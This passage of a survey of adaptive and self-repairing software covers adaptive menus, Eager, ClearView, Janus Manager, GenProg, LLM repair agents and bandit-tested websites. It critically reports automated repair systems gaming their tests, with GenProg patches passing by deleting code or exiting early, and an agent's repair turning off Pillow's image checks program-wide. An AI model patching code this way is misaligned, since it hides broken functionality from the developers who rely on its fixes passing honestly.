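How well an adaptive interface works also depends on the user's physical abilities. *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Findlater and Gajos, 2009) describes a system that measured each person's motor abilities and adjusted the layout once, at the start. In a study with 17 participants, people with motor impairments became faster and more accurate, and strongly preferred the new layout. Able-bodied people sped up less and preferred the look of the original.

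### The break-even formula

Findlater and Gajos state the general condition in words: correct changes must save more than incorrect ones cost. For speed, the break-even point is

p · t(hit) + (1 − p) · t(miss) = t(static)

Here p is the share of selections for which the program has put the right item within easy reach. The average selection takes t(hit) when it has, t(miss) when it hasn't, and t(static) with a fixed menu. Rearranging gives the accuracy the program needs:

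p = (t(miss) − t(static)) / (t(miss) − t(hit))

If a hit takes 1.0 seconds, a miss 2.4 and a selection from the fixed menu 1.6, the break-even hit rate, p, is 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or about 57 per cent. A program that guessed right half the time would slow its users down, to an average of 1.7 seconds per selection. Changing the assumed times moves the threshold considerably.

| Situation | Hit | Miss | Fixed menu | Accuracy needed |
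|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items move | 1.0 s | 2.4 s | 1.6 s | 57% |
| Items move, and the user knows the fixed menu by heart | 1.0 s | 2.4 s | 1.3 s | 79% |
| The program copies items, so a miss costs only a glance | 1.0 s | 1.8 s | 1.6 s | 25% |

The same calculation applies to a website that changes its layout for each visitor, or to an interface that a language model generates, if someone measures all three durations.

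In practice the terms are not independent, because people give up on a toolbar that often lacks the button they need. In the 2008 experiment, when the extra toolbar held the right button, people used it 71 per cent of the time at the lower accuracy and 86 per cent of the time at the higher one. Multiplying these rates by the accuracy shows that people made about 35 per cent of all their selections from the toolbar in the first case and 60 per cent in the second. Raising accuracy by 20 points therefore increased use by about 25 points.

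The formula also leaves out what people fail to learn. Findlater and Gajos report that menus with highly accurate predictions made people faster but less aware of the features they weren't using, and that people then did worse on new tasks. For software that people use for years, such as a programmer's editor, that loss could outweigh saving a few tenths of a second per selection. The reviewers found one other design that gave consistently good results. It leaves every item in place, shows the likely ones immediately and fades in the rest, so people can find an item quickly without relearning its position.

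### The self-shortening menus of Office 2000

Microsoft tried adaptive menus on far more people. By the late 1990s, reviewers were calling Office "bloated", but customers were still asking for more features. In response, Microsoft designed Office 2000 to open each menu with only some of its commands showing. Users could see the rest by waiting a few seconds or clicking an arrow at the bottom. Choosing a command from the long menu added it to the short one, and commands that went unused for a while disappeared from the short menu. People could switch the feature off or erase its records, but Findlater and McGrenere point out that they could not see or edit what it had recorded.

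*Combating the Perception of Bloat (Why the UI, Part 3)*, by a member of Microsoft's Office 2007 team, explains why the menus failed. People used such a wide range of commands that no initial short menu suited everyone. When a command was missing, the user had to read the short menu, open the long one and start again from the top, because the extra commands appeared in between the familiar ones. In the formula's terms, a miss required about two searches. The selection procedure was elaborate, but it was wrong often enough that commands seemed to come and go at random.

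The menu structure had barely changed since 1989, and many customers valued that because it saved them from retraining staff. The designers could therefore hide commands but not reorganise them. According to Microsoft, most customers, especially companies, turned the feature off.

That account is a retrospective by someone promoting the replacement, and it gives no measurements. Findlater and McGrenere report supporting evidence from a field study of Word 2000, in which 65 per cent of participants preferred an interface they had customised themselves and 15 per cent preferred the adaptive menus. But the customised interface was much sparser, so Gajos and colleagues caution that people may have been reacting to its simplicity.

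Hiding commands also made new features harder to discover. Microsoft's *New Rectangles to the Rescue?* describes how, after the menus failed to catch on, people still weren't finding the features the company had added. Someone who never saw a command had little chance to use it, and the lack of use kept it hidden. The freight company's deleted form field would create the same kind of misleading usage record, although Office users could still open the long menu.

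In January 2006 Microsoft turned personalized menus off by default in all future builds of what became Office 2007, as it announced in *The End of Personalized Menus* (2006). The main programs were moving to the Ribbon, a new interface designed without such menus. One reader of the announcement welcomed the change because the menus had made telephone support difficult. A helper would say "the seventh item" when the caller could see only six.

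### Eager, a program that wrote programs

One system from this period, Eager, did write code. *EAGER* (Cypher, 1991) describes it as a background program for Apple's HyperCard, which stored information on "cards" grouped into "stacks". Eager used programming by example, in which a computer works out a general procedure from a few demonstrations. An ordinary macro recorder, by contrast, replays the same clicks in the same places, so it fails when an icon moves or a name gets longer.

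After each user action, Eager searched its record for a similar earlier one. It treated the stretch between the two as one round of a loop and checked whether the following actions fitted the same pattern. For example, someone copying the subjects of messages into a list might copy words two to three from the top line of one card, then words two to five from the top line of the next. HyperCard also reported that the lines contained three and five words, so Eager could infer the rule "from the second word to the last".

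Eager then displayed an icon and highlighted in green whatever it predicted the user would select next. If the user did something else, Eager revised its rule. If the predictions looked right, the user could click the icon to have Eager finish the job by writing and running a program in HyperTalk, HyperCard's programming language. Eager turned a record of use into new source code, but it did not alter HyperCard itself.

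Cypher gave seven people three repetitive tasks each without telling them about Eager. They carried out 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager detected the pattern in all 17, even when people varied their method or corrected small mistakes. Six of the seven worked out that they could click the icon. Three clicked as soon as it appeared, without waiting to see whether its predictions were right.

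All seven users felt uncomfortable when Eager took over. In response, Cypher made Eager save a copy of any stack before changing it, so that users could restore the original, and added a mode that paused for approval before each step.

A more serious problem was that the green highlighting could show the next step but not where the program would stop. Someone who wanted to delete every document in a folder might find it deleting every document on the disk. Eager therefore stopped at the end of the smallest structure that fitted the pattern, such as one stack. It also could not handle tasks that involved decisions, or repetition that was spread over days. If someone went through an address book deleting people who were no longer friends, Eager could not work out the reason from the clicks.

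### Shneiderman and Maes

In 1997 Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated these questions at two conferences and published excerpts (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse each small step. Maes argued for software agents that would learn what people wanted and do some of the work for them. Most agents at the time relied on simple statistics or rules, and none were language models.

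Shneiderman argued that people should be able to understand, predict and control what their software does. With a stable interface, people learn to reach for commands without looking, and every automatic rearrangement undoes some of that learning. Direct control also keeps responsibility clear. People who delete a file themselves know they did it and can usually undo it, but if an agent deletes the file, they may not know it is gone. Better predictions would not remove this problem, because they raise p in the break-even formula without reducing the harm done by each miss, and people may check less carefully as misses become rarer.

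Maes's side points out that manual control takes time and attention, which are limited. As programs gain features and people have more information to deal with, much of the work never gets done if people must do it all by hand. Customisation doesn't solve this, because many people never customise anything, and Gajos and colleagues note that those who do often fail to update their settings when their work changes. An agent that observes someone's work can keep up with those changes, and it only has to do better than the neglected settings that person would otherwise use.

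The experiments partly support both sides. Students who arranged their own menus were faster with them than with the adaptive menu, and the unease of Eager's users supports Shneiderman's concern about control. But the 2008 results suggest that people will put up with a system they can't follow if it is right often enough. None of these studies tested an agent that acted for people over months, the case in which Maes expected the largest benefits and Shneiderman the most serious loss of control.

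The two positions are closer than the debate format suggested. In 1994 Sears and Shneiderman had themselves proposed that software monitor how often people chose each menu item and prompt them to consider a new order, showing them both the old and new versions. Findlater and McGrenere later made a similar proposal. Eager also recorded what users did and proposed changes, but left the decision to them.

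Cypher describes a system called Lantern that customised the interface without asking and abandoned a change if it detected the user undoing the effects. This saves people from answering questions, but it treats a change as accepted if they don't undo it, and some people leave a change in place because they don't know how to undo it. When Microsoft retired its adaptive menus after more than six years, the announcement included instructions for readers who had never found out how to turn them off.

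## 2003–2019: Deployed programs that repair faults their users hit

A crash is easier to interpret than an unused menu item, because hardly any users want a program to crash. By the early 2000s IBM also had a commercial reason to want programs that could deal with their own failures, because its customers ran so many interacting systems that administrators struggled to install, tune and repair them. In 2003 IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess described the company's answer, autonomic computing, named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat without conscious effort. They wanted systems to configure, optimise, heal and protect themselves through the monitor–analyse–plan–execute loop.

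That loop can easily handle restarting a failed server, but repairing the fault that caused the failure is harder because the planning stage has to produce new code.

### ClearView: using normal runs as a specification

*Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) describes ClearView, a research system that repaired faults in ordinary Windows programs without their source code. It relied on the assumption that a program usually behaves properly, so a record of its normal runs can serve as a rough specification.

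One fault from its main test illustrates the five steps. A hostile web page made Firefox compute a negative length for a piece of text. The routine that copied the text treated this length as a huge positive number, so it overwrote memory that determines what the processor runs next.

ClearView first records the values that the processor's instructions handle during normal runs and infers invariants, which are statements about those values that have held every time. The version in this test used three kinds: a value is always one of a known set, a value never falls below a certain number, or one value never exceeds another. For the text in Firefox, it inferred that the length was always at least one.

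Monitors then watch for failures. One detects writes past the end of a block of memory, and another detects illegal jumps, such as a jump into an attacker's code. Either monitor shuts the program down before the attacker's code can run and reports where the failure happened.

In the third step, ClearView finds out which invariants the failure breaks. It inserts small patches that only check the invariants near the failure, then waits for the same failure to happen twice more. If an invariant held in every normal run but broke just before each failure, it is probably related to the fault.

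For each of these invariants, ClearView generates candidate patches that force it to hold. In the Firefox example, the patch sets the length to one whenever it is less than one. If the broken invariant concerns which function the program calls, the candidates include calling a function that normal runs have called at that point, skipping the call, and returning early from the surrounding procedure.

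Finally, ClearView ranks the candidate patches by how the program behaves with each one in place. A patch succeeds each time the program runs for at least ten seconds without failing or crashing. Its score is its successes minus its failures, plus a bonus if it has never failed. A patch with five successes and one failure scores 4, so it ranks below a patch with four successes and no failures. The best patch runs on every machine in the group, and a later crash can lower its rank.

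ClearView installs and removes patches while the program is running, without a programmer's approval, so it is self-modifying software in the strict sense. Unlike a JIT compiler's changes, its patches alter what the program computes, but only when the program violates an invariant.

### The attack on Firefox

DARPA, the US defence research agency, hired the security company Sparta to attack ClearView, and eleven Sparta engineers did so in February 2008. They used ten exploits, each of which let an attacker run code in an unprotected copy of Firefox 1.0.0. They had ClearView's source code and its makers' notes on its weaknesses.

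ClearView blocked all ten exploits, at first by closing the browser. For seven of them, it then generated a patch that let Firefox keep running and displaying pages when attacked. Three of the seven took four attacks to patch, the minimum, because ClearView needed one to detect the failure, two to check the invariants and one to try a patch. Another took twelve because it exploited three faults in turn, and ClearView had to patch each separately. ClearView also sent the finished patches to machines that had not been attacked. Perkins and colleagues cite an average of 28 days for human maintainers to develop and distribute a fix for such errors.

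ClearView initially failed to patch two of the three remaining faults because of the configuration the researchers had chosen. In one case it searched too few procedures for invariants, and in the other the training pages hadn't exercised the relevant code. After the researchers corrected these problems, ClearView patched both faults. Patching the third required an invariant about the sum of several lengths, which ClearView couldn't express.

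Sparta chose 57 legitimate web pages to check whether the patches had damaged the browser, and its engineers saw no difference between the patched and unpatched versions. They also tried to make ClearView install a patch when there was no attack, but failed. The test was easier than everyday use, though, because ClearView had learnt from 12 web pages that its makers chose to exercise parts of Firefox with known vulnerabilities. The test also didn't cover machines that send false data to the group, because the rules excluded them.

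A patch that lets a program survive an attack may not correct the underlying fault. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined ClearView's nine successful patches and judged at least four of them correct. In one case, ClearView's patch preserved more functionality than the human fix. Firefox's developers responded to a fault in an extension to the GIF image format by removing support for the extension, whereas ClearView's patch changed a negative position to zero and the image displayed correctly.

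### Janus Manager's nightly repairs

Janus Manager produced new source code, whereas ClearView could only push a program back towards what it had done before. The Janus rehabilitation centre in Reykjavik began using Janus Manager in March 2016, and more than 40 staff came to rely on it to coordinate treatment, keep journals and produce reports and bills. They kept asking for new features, and the centre's very small development team added about one a week that spring and summer, releasing a good deal of poorly tested code.

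*Fixing Bugs in Your Sleep* (Haraldsson, Woodward and colleagues, 2017) describes how, from September 2016, the program searched at night for repairs to faults that staff had run into during the day. It used genetic improvement, a search modelled on evolution that makes many random variations of an existing program, keeps the ones that score best and varies those again.

During the day, Janus Manager logged exceptions, the errors that Python raises when it can't carry out a step. A handler around the whole program caught every exception the developers hadn't anticipated and recorded its type, its location and the input that caused it. The nightly routine began after the last user logged off and dealt with the most frequent errors first.

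For each error, it generated tests from the input that had caused the failure. It made 100 copies of the input, each with one random change, such as adding odd characters to text, writing a date in another format or changing a whole number by up to three. It kept the copies that triggered the same exception and varied those in turn, until a batch produced no new failures or it had tried 1,000 inputs. Every input it kept became a test that failed if the exception occurred again.

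The routine then searched for a repair among lists of edits to the source code. An edit might delete a line, copy one to another place, swap two lines or change a < to a <=. Each generation contained 50 lists, and each list's score depended on how many tests the edited program passed. To make the next generation, the routine picked half of the lists, favouring those with higher scores, and varied them by adding an edit, cutting the list short or changing one edit. New random lists made up the other half. The search ended when a version passed every test or when staff were about to arrive for work.

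In the morning, the developers received a report of the errors, the new tests and any repairs that had passed, with the shortest repair recommended. They could accept, build on or discard it. Because a programmer decided on each change, Janus Manager falls just outside the strict definition of self-modifying software, although it carried out every earlier stage of the loop by itself.

In six months the routine found and repaired 22 bugs. Staff had triggered them 91 times, and a single bug accounted for 36. No repair took more than ten generations, or 500 lists of edits, which is plausible given that the average function was only 26 lines long. The developers accepted 14 of the repairs unchanged, removed edits that had no effect from four, and adjusted the other four by hand. They also cut 408 generated tests to 29 by discarding duplicates. Haraldsson and colleagues, who include a member of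 the centre's staff, estimate that the system roughly halved the cost of maintenance.

### The missing time of day

One of the trimmed repairs concerned a function that looked for meeting rooms that were free regularly on a given weekday. Users sometimes left out the time of day, and the function crashed. With shortened names, the repaired code reads:

```
try:
    start = parse(form.get("time", "08:00"), "%H:%M")
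except ValueError:
    start = clock(8, 0)
```

The second line is the original code. It takes the time from the user's request, or 08:00 if the request has no such field, and converts the text into a time. Presumably the default didn't help because a blank box still sends the field, but with no text in it. Python raises a ValueError when empty text is converted into a time.

The repair catches that error and uses eight in the morning, the time the original programmer had intended. The search built the repair from three edits, each copying an existing line to a new position. It had also proposed a fourth edit that repeated the last line, but the developers removed it.

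The repair also shows a weakness in the method. The generated tests check only that the exception doesn't recur, so code that gives a wrong answer can pass them. The new code catches every ValueError, including the one that Python raises when someone types "7:00 PM" instead of "19:00". That user would now see the rooms free at eight in the morning, with no warning. The program would log no error either, so the next night's routine would not find the fault.

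Haraldsson and colleagues acknowledge that a test of this kind can mislead both the search and the developers, and they rely on the developers to notice bad repairs. In one case, a line that read times as hours and minutes had crashed on an input that included seconds, and the search replaced it with a line that required seconds. By itself, the new line would crash on "14:30", which the old one had accepted. This was one of the four repairs that the developers adjusted by hand.

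The researchers also report that nobody found other bugs in the released program during the six months, though staff may not have noticed every wrong answer.

### GenProg and patches that delete functions

Work on GenProg, the best-known repair system of the period, had already shown that this kind of search can go badly wrong when it relies on tests. GenProg starts with a C program and a test suite with at least one test the program fails. It evolves patches by deleting statements, or by inserting and swapping statements from elsewhere in the program, and scores each patch by the tests the patched program passes. In 2012 its creators reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each.

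Qi and colleagues re-examined the reported patches and found that for 37 of the 55 bugs, none gave the right outputs even on the test suite that GenProg had used. Some of the tests ignored the program's output and checked only whether it finished with exit code 0, the conventional signal of success. A patch could pass such a test by making the program exit immediately with that code.

That left 18 bugs with at least one patch that did pass the tests, and GenProg had produced a correct patch for only two of them. Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion. They removed a line or block of code, or inserted a command to stop early so that the code after it never ran. Some removed features that users would want, and others introduced new security vulnerabilities.

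Qi and colleagues built Kali to see how much GenProg's elaborate search contributed. Kali could only remove functionality, by deleting code, forcing a condition to be always true or always false, or making a function return early. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs and correct patches for three, slightly more than GenProg in both cases.

If the freight company's booking form crashed whenever a customer entered a dangerous-goods number in an unusual format, a patch that deleted the field would stop the crashes. It would also pass every test that left the field blank, as 94 per cent of bookings do.

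When Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again, it found no patches at all. One likely reason is that most of the correct repairs were outside the range of changes GenProg could make. Another is that its score did little to guide the search. A program with one failing test already passes all the others, so a partial repair usually scores no better than the unpatched program. Janus Manager had the same problem, since 16 of its 22 bugs yielded only one distinct test, but it searched much shorter pieces of code.

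Prophet, a later system, did better by using information from outside the test suite. It learnt from patches written by human developers and correctly repaired 14 of the same 105 bugs.

### SapFix and its reviewers

By 2019 Facebook was using automatic repair on apps with a vast number of users. Its tool SapFix tried to fix crashes found by Sapienz, which operates an Android app much as a person would, looking for sequences of taps and inputs that make it crash. Many of the users who hit these faults were therefore simulated, so Facebook could catch a fault before real people encountered it. SapFix could undo the change that had introduced the crash, apply a template based on developers' earlier fixes, or try small edits to the code.

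SapFix then sent the patch to an engineer. According to Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz*, engineers always decided whether to release a fix. They approved some of the patches for production, which Facebook believed was a first for machine-generated fixes in a codebase of that size. Reviewing a patch takes an engineer's time, but an engineer can recognise that it has removed a feature even if no test covers that feature.

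### Repair agents in 2025 and 2026

Since then, language models have largely replaced evolutionary search and templates for generating repairs. An agent reads the error report, searches the code, edits it and runs the tests, and can use the results to try again. Most of these agents repair other programs, unlike MOSS, which rewrites an agent's own harness.

Agents that respond to faults in live services usually finish by opening a pull request, a proposed change that a developer can merge or reject. *From Bug Report to Pull Request* (Milev, Kanagala and Cholette, 2026) describes Sherlock, an agent at the travel company Navan. Sherlock traces a reported error through production records to the code responsible and writes a fix. It produced pull requests for 41 of 100 reports, in an average of 9 minutes, compared with 4.2 hours for the manual process. But Navan counts a report as resolved once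 the pull request exists, so the result doesn't show how many of the 41 fixes engineers accepted.

The error-monitoring company Sentry runs a similar system on its own products. In 2026 it began automatically finding a suitable engineer to review each pull request. Engineers then acted on about 21 per cent more pull requests, but the number closed without merging also rose by about 12.5 per cent. Sentry attributes this rise to duplicate fixes and to engineers preferring a more thorough repair. It reports only these relative changes, so its overall acceptance rate is unknown.

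In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) studied 198 null-pointer errors, which are crashes that occur when a program tries to use an object that doesn't exist. Google's systems had reported the errors automatically, and an agent tried to repair them during a live deployment. People who owned or reviewed the code judged 38 per cent of the patches correct.

The researchers then added a filter that runs after the ordinary build and test checks. A language model uses the error report and the original code to describe what a correct fix should achieve, and a second call to the model compares the patch with that description. Of the patches that passed, 62 per cent were correct. The filter saves engineers from reviewing many bad patches, though it may also discard some good ones.

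Two larger deployments start from failing tests, so they deal with faults that developers' own checks have caught. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) covers three months of use at Meta, where an agent tries to repair code already in the main codebase. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, which suggests repairs to Google's developers before their changes enter the codebase. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) tracks 8,106 pull requests in which agents proposed fixes to public projects.

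| Setting | What prompts the repair | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Google, null-pointer errors | Automatic crash report | 38% of patches, or 62% of those that pass the filter |
| Meta | Failing test in the main codebase | 25.5% of all fixes, or 31.5% of those reviewed |
| Google, FlowAgent | Failing test before a change goes in | 9.7% of fixes posted, or 44% of those opened |
| Public projects | Various fixing tasks | 65% of pull requests |

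These percentages can't be used to rank the agents, because the tasks and counting methods differ. FlowAgent posted fixes on 295,508 changes, but developers opened only 65,069 of the fixes and applied 28,554. Three experienced developers assessed its fixes for 195 test failures and found 67 per cent correct. Much of the low application rate is therefore due to developers not opening the fixes.

Fixes also need to arrive before the developer moves on. FlowAgent took a median of about 10 minutes to find a fix. Half of Google's developers make another edit within 27 minutes of learning about a failure, and a quarter do so within 7. FlowAgent discarded 126,310 fixes, about 30 per cent of those it found, because the developer had already moved on.

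In public projects too, a rejected repair isn't always a bad one. Of the pull requests that developers closed without merging, 22 per cent were closed because another pull request solved the same problem, 18 per cent because tests failed, and 15 per cent because the fix was incorrect or incomplete.

The models can still fail to repair difficult faults. *SoK* (2026), a study of bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, tested 13 configurations on 80 crashes. It chose crashes for which developers had needed to revise their first fix. The best configuration repaired five. Telling a model exactly which function to change produced only two correct repairs, so locating the fault was not the main difficulty.

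The problem that Qi and colleagues found in GenProg persists. In *DEIA*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on crash reports from apps for HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system. In 25 of 29 cases, the agent's first added line was exactly where the reference repair made its change. But the researchers ran only two of the 58 checks they had designed to test whether valid behaviour near the fault survived the repair, so most of the patches could have stopped a crash by disabling something useful without the researchers noticing.

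### What happens after a fix goes in

An accepted fix can still cause trouble later. One sign is a commit that reverses earlier changes, and *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) looked for such commits in the 90 days after pull requests were merged in public projects. It found them after 11.5 per cent of human pull requests, 6.1 per cent of those from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5 per cent of those from an agent called Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate.

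The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025 and cover all kinds of programming, so they give only a rough idea of how repairs fare in production. People also choose which tasks to give each agent, and Codex may have received easier ones. The measure is also imprecise because it relies on the history of the file that each pull request changed most. It could count the reversal of somebody else's change, and it misses faulty code that developers rewrite without reverting the change.

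Human review seems to reduce the maintenance that agents' code needs. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) studied 182 projects and found that each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of changes merged without review was associated with about 6 per cent more maintenance. Projects that skip review may be careless in other ways, so review itself may not explain the whole difference.

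### Repairing a program in mid-crash

A pull request comes too late to help the person whose work the crash interrupted. Another approach pauses the program when it fails and has a language model write code that repairs the program's data, so that the same run can continue. ClearView did something similar, but the model can respond to a new failure the first time it occurs. The source code doesn't change, so the program will need another repair the next time someone triggers the fault.

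Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories*, tried this on 265 errors from 18 real projects. The best combination, Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, got the program to run to completion in 38 per cent of cases. In 29 per cent, the program also passed the relevant test.

Some of the repairs that passed were risky. In one example, the image library Pillow stopped because an image file ended too early. An agent could let it continue by turning on a setting that allows incomplete images. But the setting applies to the whole program, so Pillow would then skip some checks on later images too.

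Tan and colleagues built HealGuard to catch such side effects. Developers list the operations they want to protect, such as deleting files or checking inputs, and HealGuard tracks whether any value that the repair changed could reach one of them. It flagged 95 of the 545 repaired runs that had passed their tests. In a separate trial with prepared cases, it flagged all 342 unsafe repairs but also 234 of the 342 safe ones. When HealGuard rejects a repair, the program raises its original error, so at that rate users would still see the crash in about two-thirds of the cases where the repair was safe.

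## 2009–2025: Websites and servers that pick their own version by live trial

Developers often have to choose between versions of a program that both work, with no crash to show which is worse. An online shop may have two working checkout pages, and a web server can keep popular files in memory or read them from disk each time. The better version depends on who uses the program and what they do with it, so developers can't identify it in advance.

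Some websites and servers use live trials to choose between versions of their own software. People write the alternative parts, such as several headlines, page layouts or ways of storing files. The system tries different combinations on real traffic, measures a result such as sales or response time, and learns which combination to use. Like adaptive menus, most of these systems write no code, but one research group had its software generate new components from records of use.

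### A/B tests and bandit algorithms

Sites usually compare two pages with an A/B test, which shows each visitor page A or page B at random, normally in equal shares. Suppose a shop has shown each page to 200 people, and A has made 12 sales (6 per cent) and B 18 (9 per cent). If the pages were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four, so the shop should keep testing. It needs about 1,200 visitors per page to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between 6 and 9 per cent at the conventional 5 per cent significance level. If B really is three points better, the shop loses about 30 sales by showing A to another 1,000 people.

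A bandit algorithm reduces that cost by changing the shares during the trial. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler facing several machines has to divide the available pulls between trying machines out and playing the one that has paid best so far. Porter, Grieves and colleagues (2016), in *REX*, explain a common method, Thompson sampling, which plays each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results to date. For the two checkout pages it works like this:

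1. Before the trial, the algorithm treats every sales rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely.
2. After 12 sales and 188 visits without a sale, the plausible rates for A form a bell-shaped curve, the Beta distribution with parameters 13 and 189. Its average is 6.4 per cent and its standard deviation is 1.7 points.
3. B's 18 sales and 182 visits without a sale give the Beta distribution with parameters 19 and 183, which has an average of 9.4 per cent and a standard deviation of 2.0 points.
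4. When a visitor arrives, the algorithm draws one random rate from each curve and shows the page with the higher draw.

On average B's draw exceeds A's by 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 2.7. B therefore has the higher draw, and is shown, for about 87 per cent of visitors. If that share held for the next 1,000 visitors, 130 would see A, compared with 500 in the A/B test, and the shop would lose about 4 sales instead of 15. In practice the algorithm recalculates the curves as results come in.

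If A's low figure was bad luck, the visitors it still gets can correct it. A page with few visits has a wide curve, so it often produces high draws and gets more visits. But the algorithm collects little data on pages it rarely shows. A shop that wants to know how much better B is, perhaps to decide whether a redesign was worth paying for, learns more from an even split.

### Matching the page to the visitor

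Both methods look for one page that suits everyone. Hauser, Urban and colleagues (2009), in *Website Morphing*, tried to find the best page for each kind of visitor, using an experimental website that sold broadband for the British telecoms company BT. They sorted people by cognitive style, the way someone prefers to take in and weigh information, on four two-way scales:

- leader or follower
- analytic and visual, or holistic and verbal
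- impulsive or deliberative
- reader or listener

This made 16 groups. The page could use pictures or words, give a lot of information or a little, and focus on a few plans or cover them all, which made eight versions. The system had to learn each version's sales rate for each group, 128 rates in all.

Real customers wouldn't fill in a psychological questionnaire before buying broadband, so the system inferred their style from their clicks. The researchers first paid 835 people £15 each to explore one of the eight versions, answer questions about their style and state how likely they were to buy. From these records they estimated which links each group preferred. The system then used Bayes' theorem to estimate from a visitor's clicks which group the visitor belonged to. For example, suppose analytic people choose a price table 60 per cent of the time and holistic people 30 per cent, and the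 two groups are equally common. One click on a price table raises the probability that a visitor is analytic from 50 to 67 per cent, and three clicks raise it to 89 per cent. The BT system waited for about ten clicks before changing the page.

It chose the new page by Gittins index, a solution to the bandit problem that the mathematician John Gittins published in 1979. A page's index is the sales rate that an alternative page, whose rate is already known for certain, would need for showing it to be as valuable in the long run as continuing to experiment with the real page. The system shows the page with the highest index. Little-tested pages have indices well above their observed sales rates, because a trial might reveal a better page that thousands of later visitors would see. As results accumulate, the index falls towards the true rate.

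Hauser and colleagues simulated this for one group whose best page sold to 40.2 per cent of visitors. All eight indices started near 0.7. The system had mostly settled on the best page by about the 1,200th visitor. Around the 2,500th, a run of luck made it switch briefly to a page with a true rate of 39.0 per cent. Even so, it made 97 per cent of the sales it would have made by showing the best page from the start. When a visitor's group was uncertain, the system averaged each page's indices across the groups, weighted by the probability that the visitor belonged to each.

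The main simulation covered 80,000 visitors:

| How the site chooses a page | Visitors who buy | Gain over a random page |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.1% | – |
| Best single page for everyone | 36.3% | 13.1% |
| Matched to style inferred from 10 clicks | 38.4% | 19.9% |
| Matched to style inferred from 50 clicks | 38.7% | 20.6% |
| Matched to style known for certain | 38.8% | 21.0% |

Hauser and colleagues estimated that a gain of 20 per cent over a random page would bring BT about $80 million in revenue. About two-thirds of that gain came from finding the best single page, which an ordinary bandit algorithm could do without guessing anything about the visitor. A company that had already chosen a sensible page would also gain less.

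The simulated visitors bought at rates the researchers had estimated from people's stated intentions, and chose between links that differed more clearly than those on BT's actual experimental site. A later paper, *Morphing Banner Advertising* (Urban, Liberali and colleagues, 2014), acknowledges that BT never paid for a large enough field test and that a small one produced no significant result. It estimates that a substantial gain would require 10,000 to 20,000 visitors.

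Their own field test was large enough. In April and May 2011 they used the method to choose advertisements for refurbished smartphones on the technology site CNET, where 116,168 people saw the advertisements 451,524 times. On pages about smartphones, the click rate for matched advertisements was higher than for randomly chosen ones, by 83 per cent per advertisement shown and 97 per cent per person. But those pages accounted for only 13 per cent of the advertisements shown. Elsewhere the matched advertisements did slightly worse than the random ones, though the difference was at best marginally significant. Because the comparison was again with random choice, some of the gain may come from dropping weak advertisements rather than from matching them to people. Among the wide advertisements at the top of the page, for example, the same one was best for all four groups in this test.

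### Pages that evolve

A site can try all of eight versions, but a page with nine adjustable elements may have hundreds of thousands. Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues (2017), in *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation*, introduced Sentient Ascend, a commercial system that searches such spaces with an evolutionary method similar to the one Janus Manager used on faulty code. Its objective is the conversion rate, the share of visitors who take a desired action such as buying or registering. Miikkulainen, Brundage and colleagues, in *Ascend by Evolv*, give a fuller account of the steps:

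1. Designers list the elements that may change, such as the headline or button colour, and write the alternatives for each. The existing page serves as the control.
2. Ascend creates a first generation of pages, each of which differs from the control in one element.
3. It shows each page to about 2,000 visitors and estimates the probability that the page is better than the control.
4. It keeps the better half of the pages and discards the rest.
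5. It makes new pages by mixing the elements of two survivors and occasionally changing an element at random, then tests them in the same way.

In late 2016 a site that connects people with online degree programmes used Ascend on a search form that its designers had already refined by hand. Nine elements with two to nine alternatives each gave 381,024 possible forms. Testing each one on 2,000 visitors would have taken 762 million visits, or more than 200 years at the site's rate of traffic. Ascend tested 111 forms in 60 days, on 599,008 visits. The conversion rate was 5.61 per cent for the control and 8.22 per cent for the best new form.

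That second figure needs checking, because the best result in a large trial is usually partly luck. If all 37 forms in the first generation had had a true rate of 5.61 per cent, the luckiest would have scored about 6.7 per cent after 2,000 visits each. The team therefore ran a separate A/B test of about 6,500 visits, in which the winner beat the control by 43.5 per cent. Miikkulainen and colleagues later proposed setting aside about a tenth of the traffic for a final test, in which a bandit algorithm would choose among the best pages from every generation. In simulations this picked significantly better winners.

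The winning form had a bright background and a white button with black text. It worked because the background stood out from a blue banner that Ascend could not change. The site's designers, who called Ascend "the ugly widget generator", would probably not have tried that combination. A standard alternative, the Taguchi method, tests a small, balanced set of combinations and averages the results for each element. This works only if the elements don't affect one another. In simulations with independent elements, the Taguchi method eventually found pages as good as Ascend's, but when elements interacted, it did worse at every level of traffic.

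Miikkulainen and colleagues also list 11 commercial uses, in which conversion rose by 9 to 434 per cent, with a median of 38 per cent. The company chose these examples, and the list gives no visitor numbers or separate A/B tests, so chance may explain a large part of some increases. Customers also limited what Ascend could find, because designers used to A/B tests offered few alternatives and often stopped the search at the first clear improvement.

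### A server that reassembles itself

Barry Porter's group at Lancaster University used live trials to choose the components inside a program. The web server in *REX* has more than 30 small components, some of which have several versions. It can handle simultaneous requests in two ways. With either one, it can send files without compression or caching (1 way), compress them (2 ways), cache popular ones (6 ways), or do both (12 ways). That gives 2 × 21 = 42 working versions of the server, which return the same files at different speeds.

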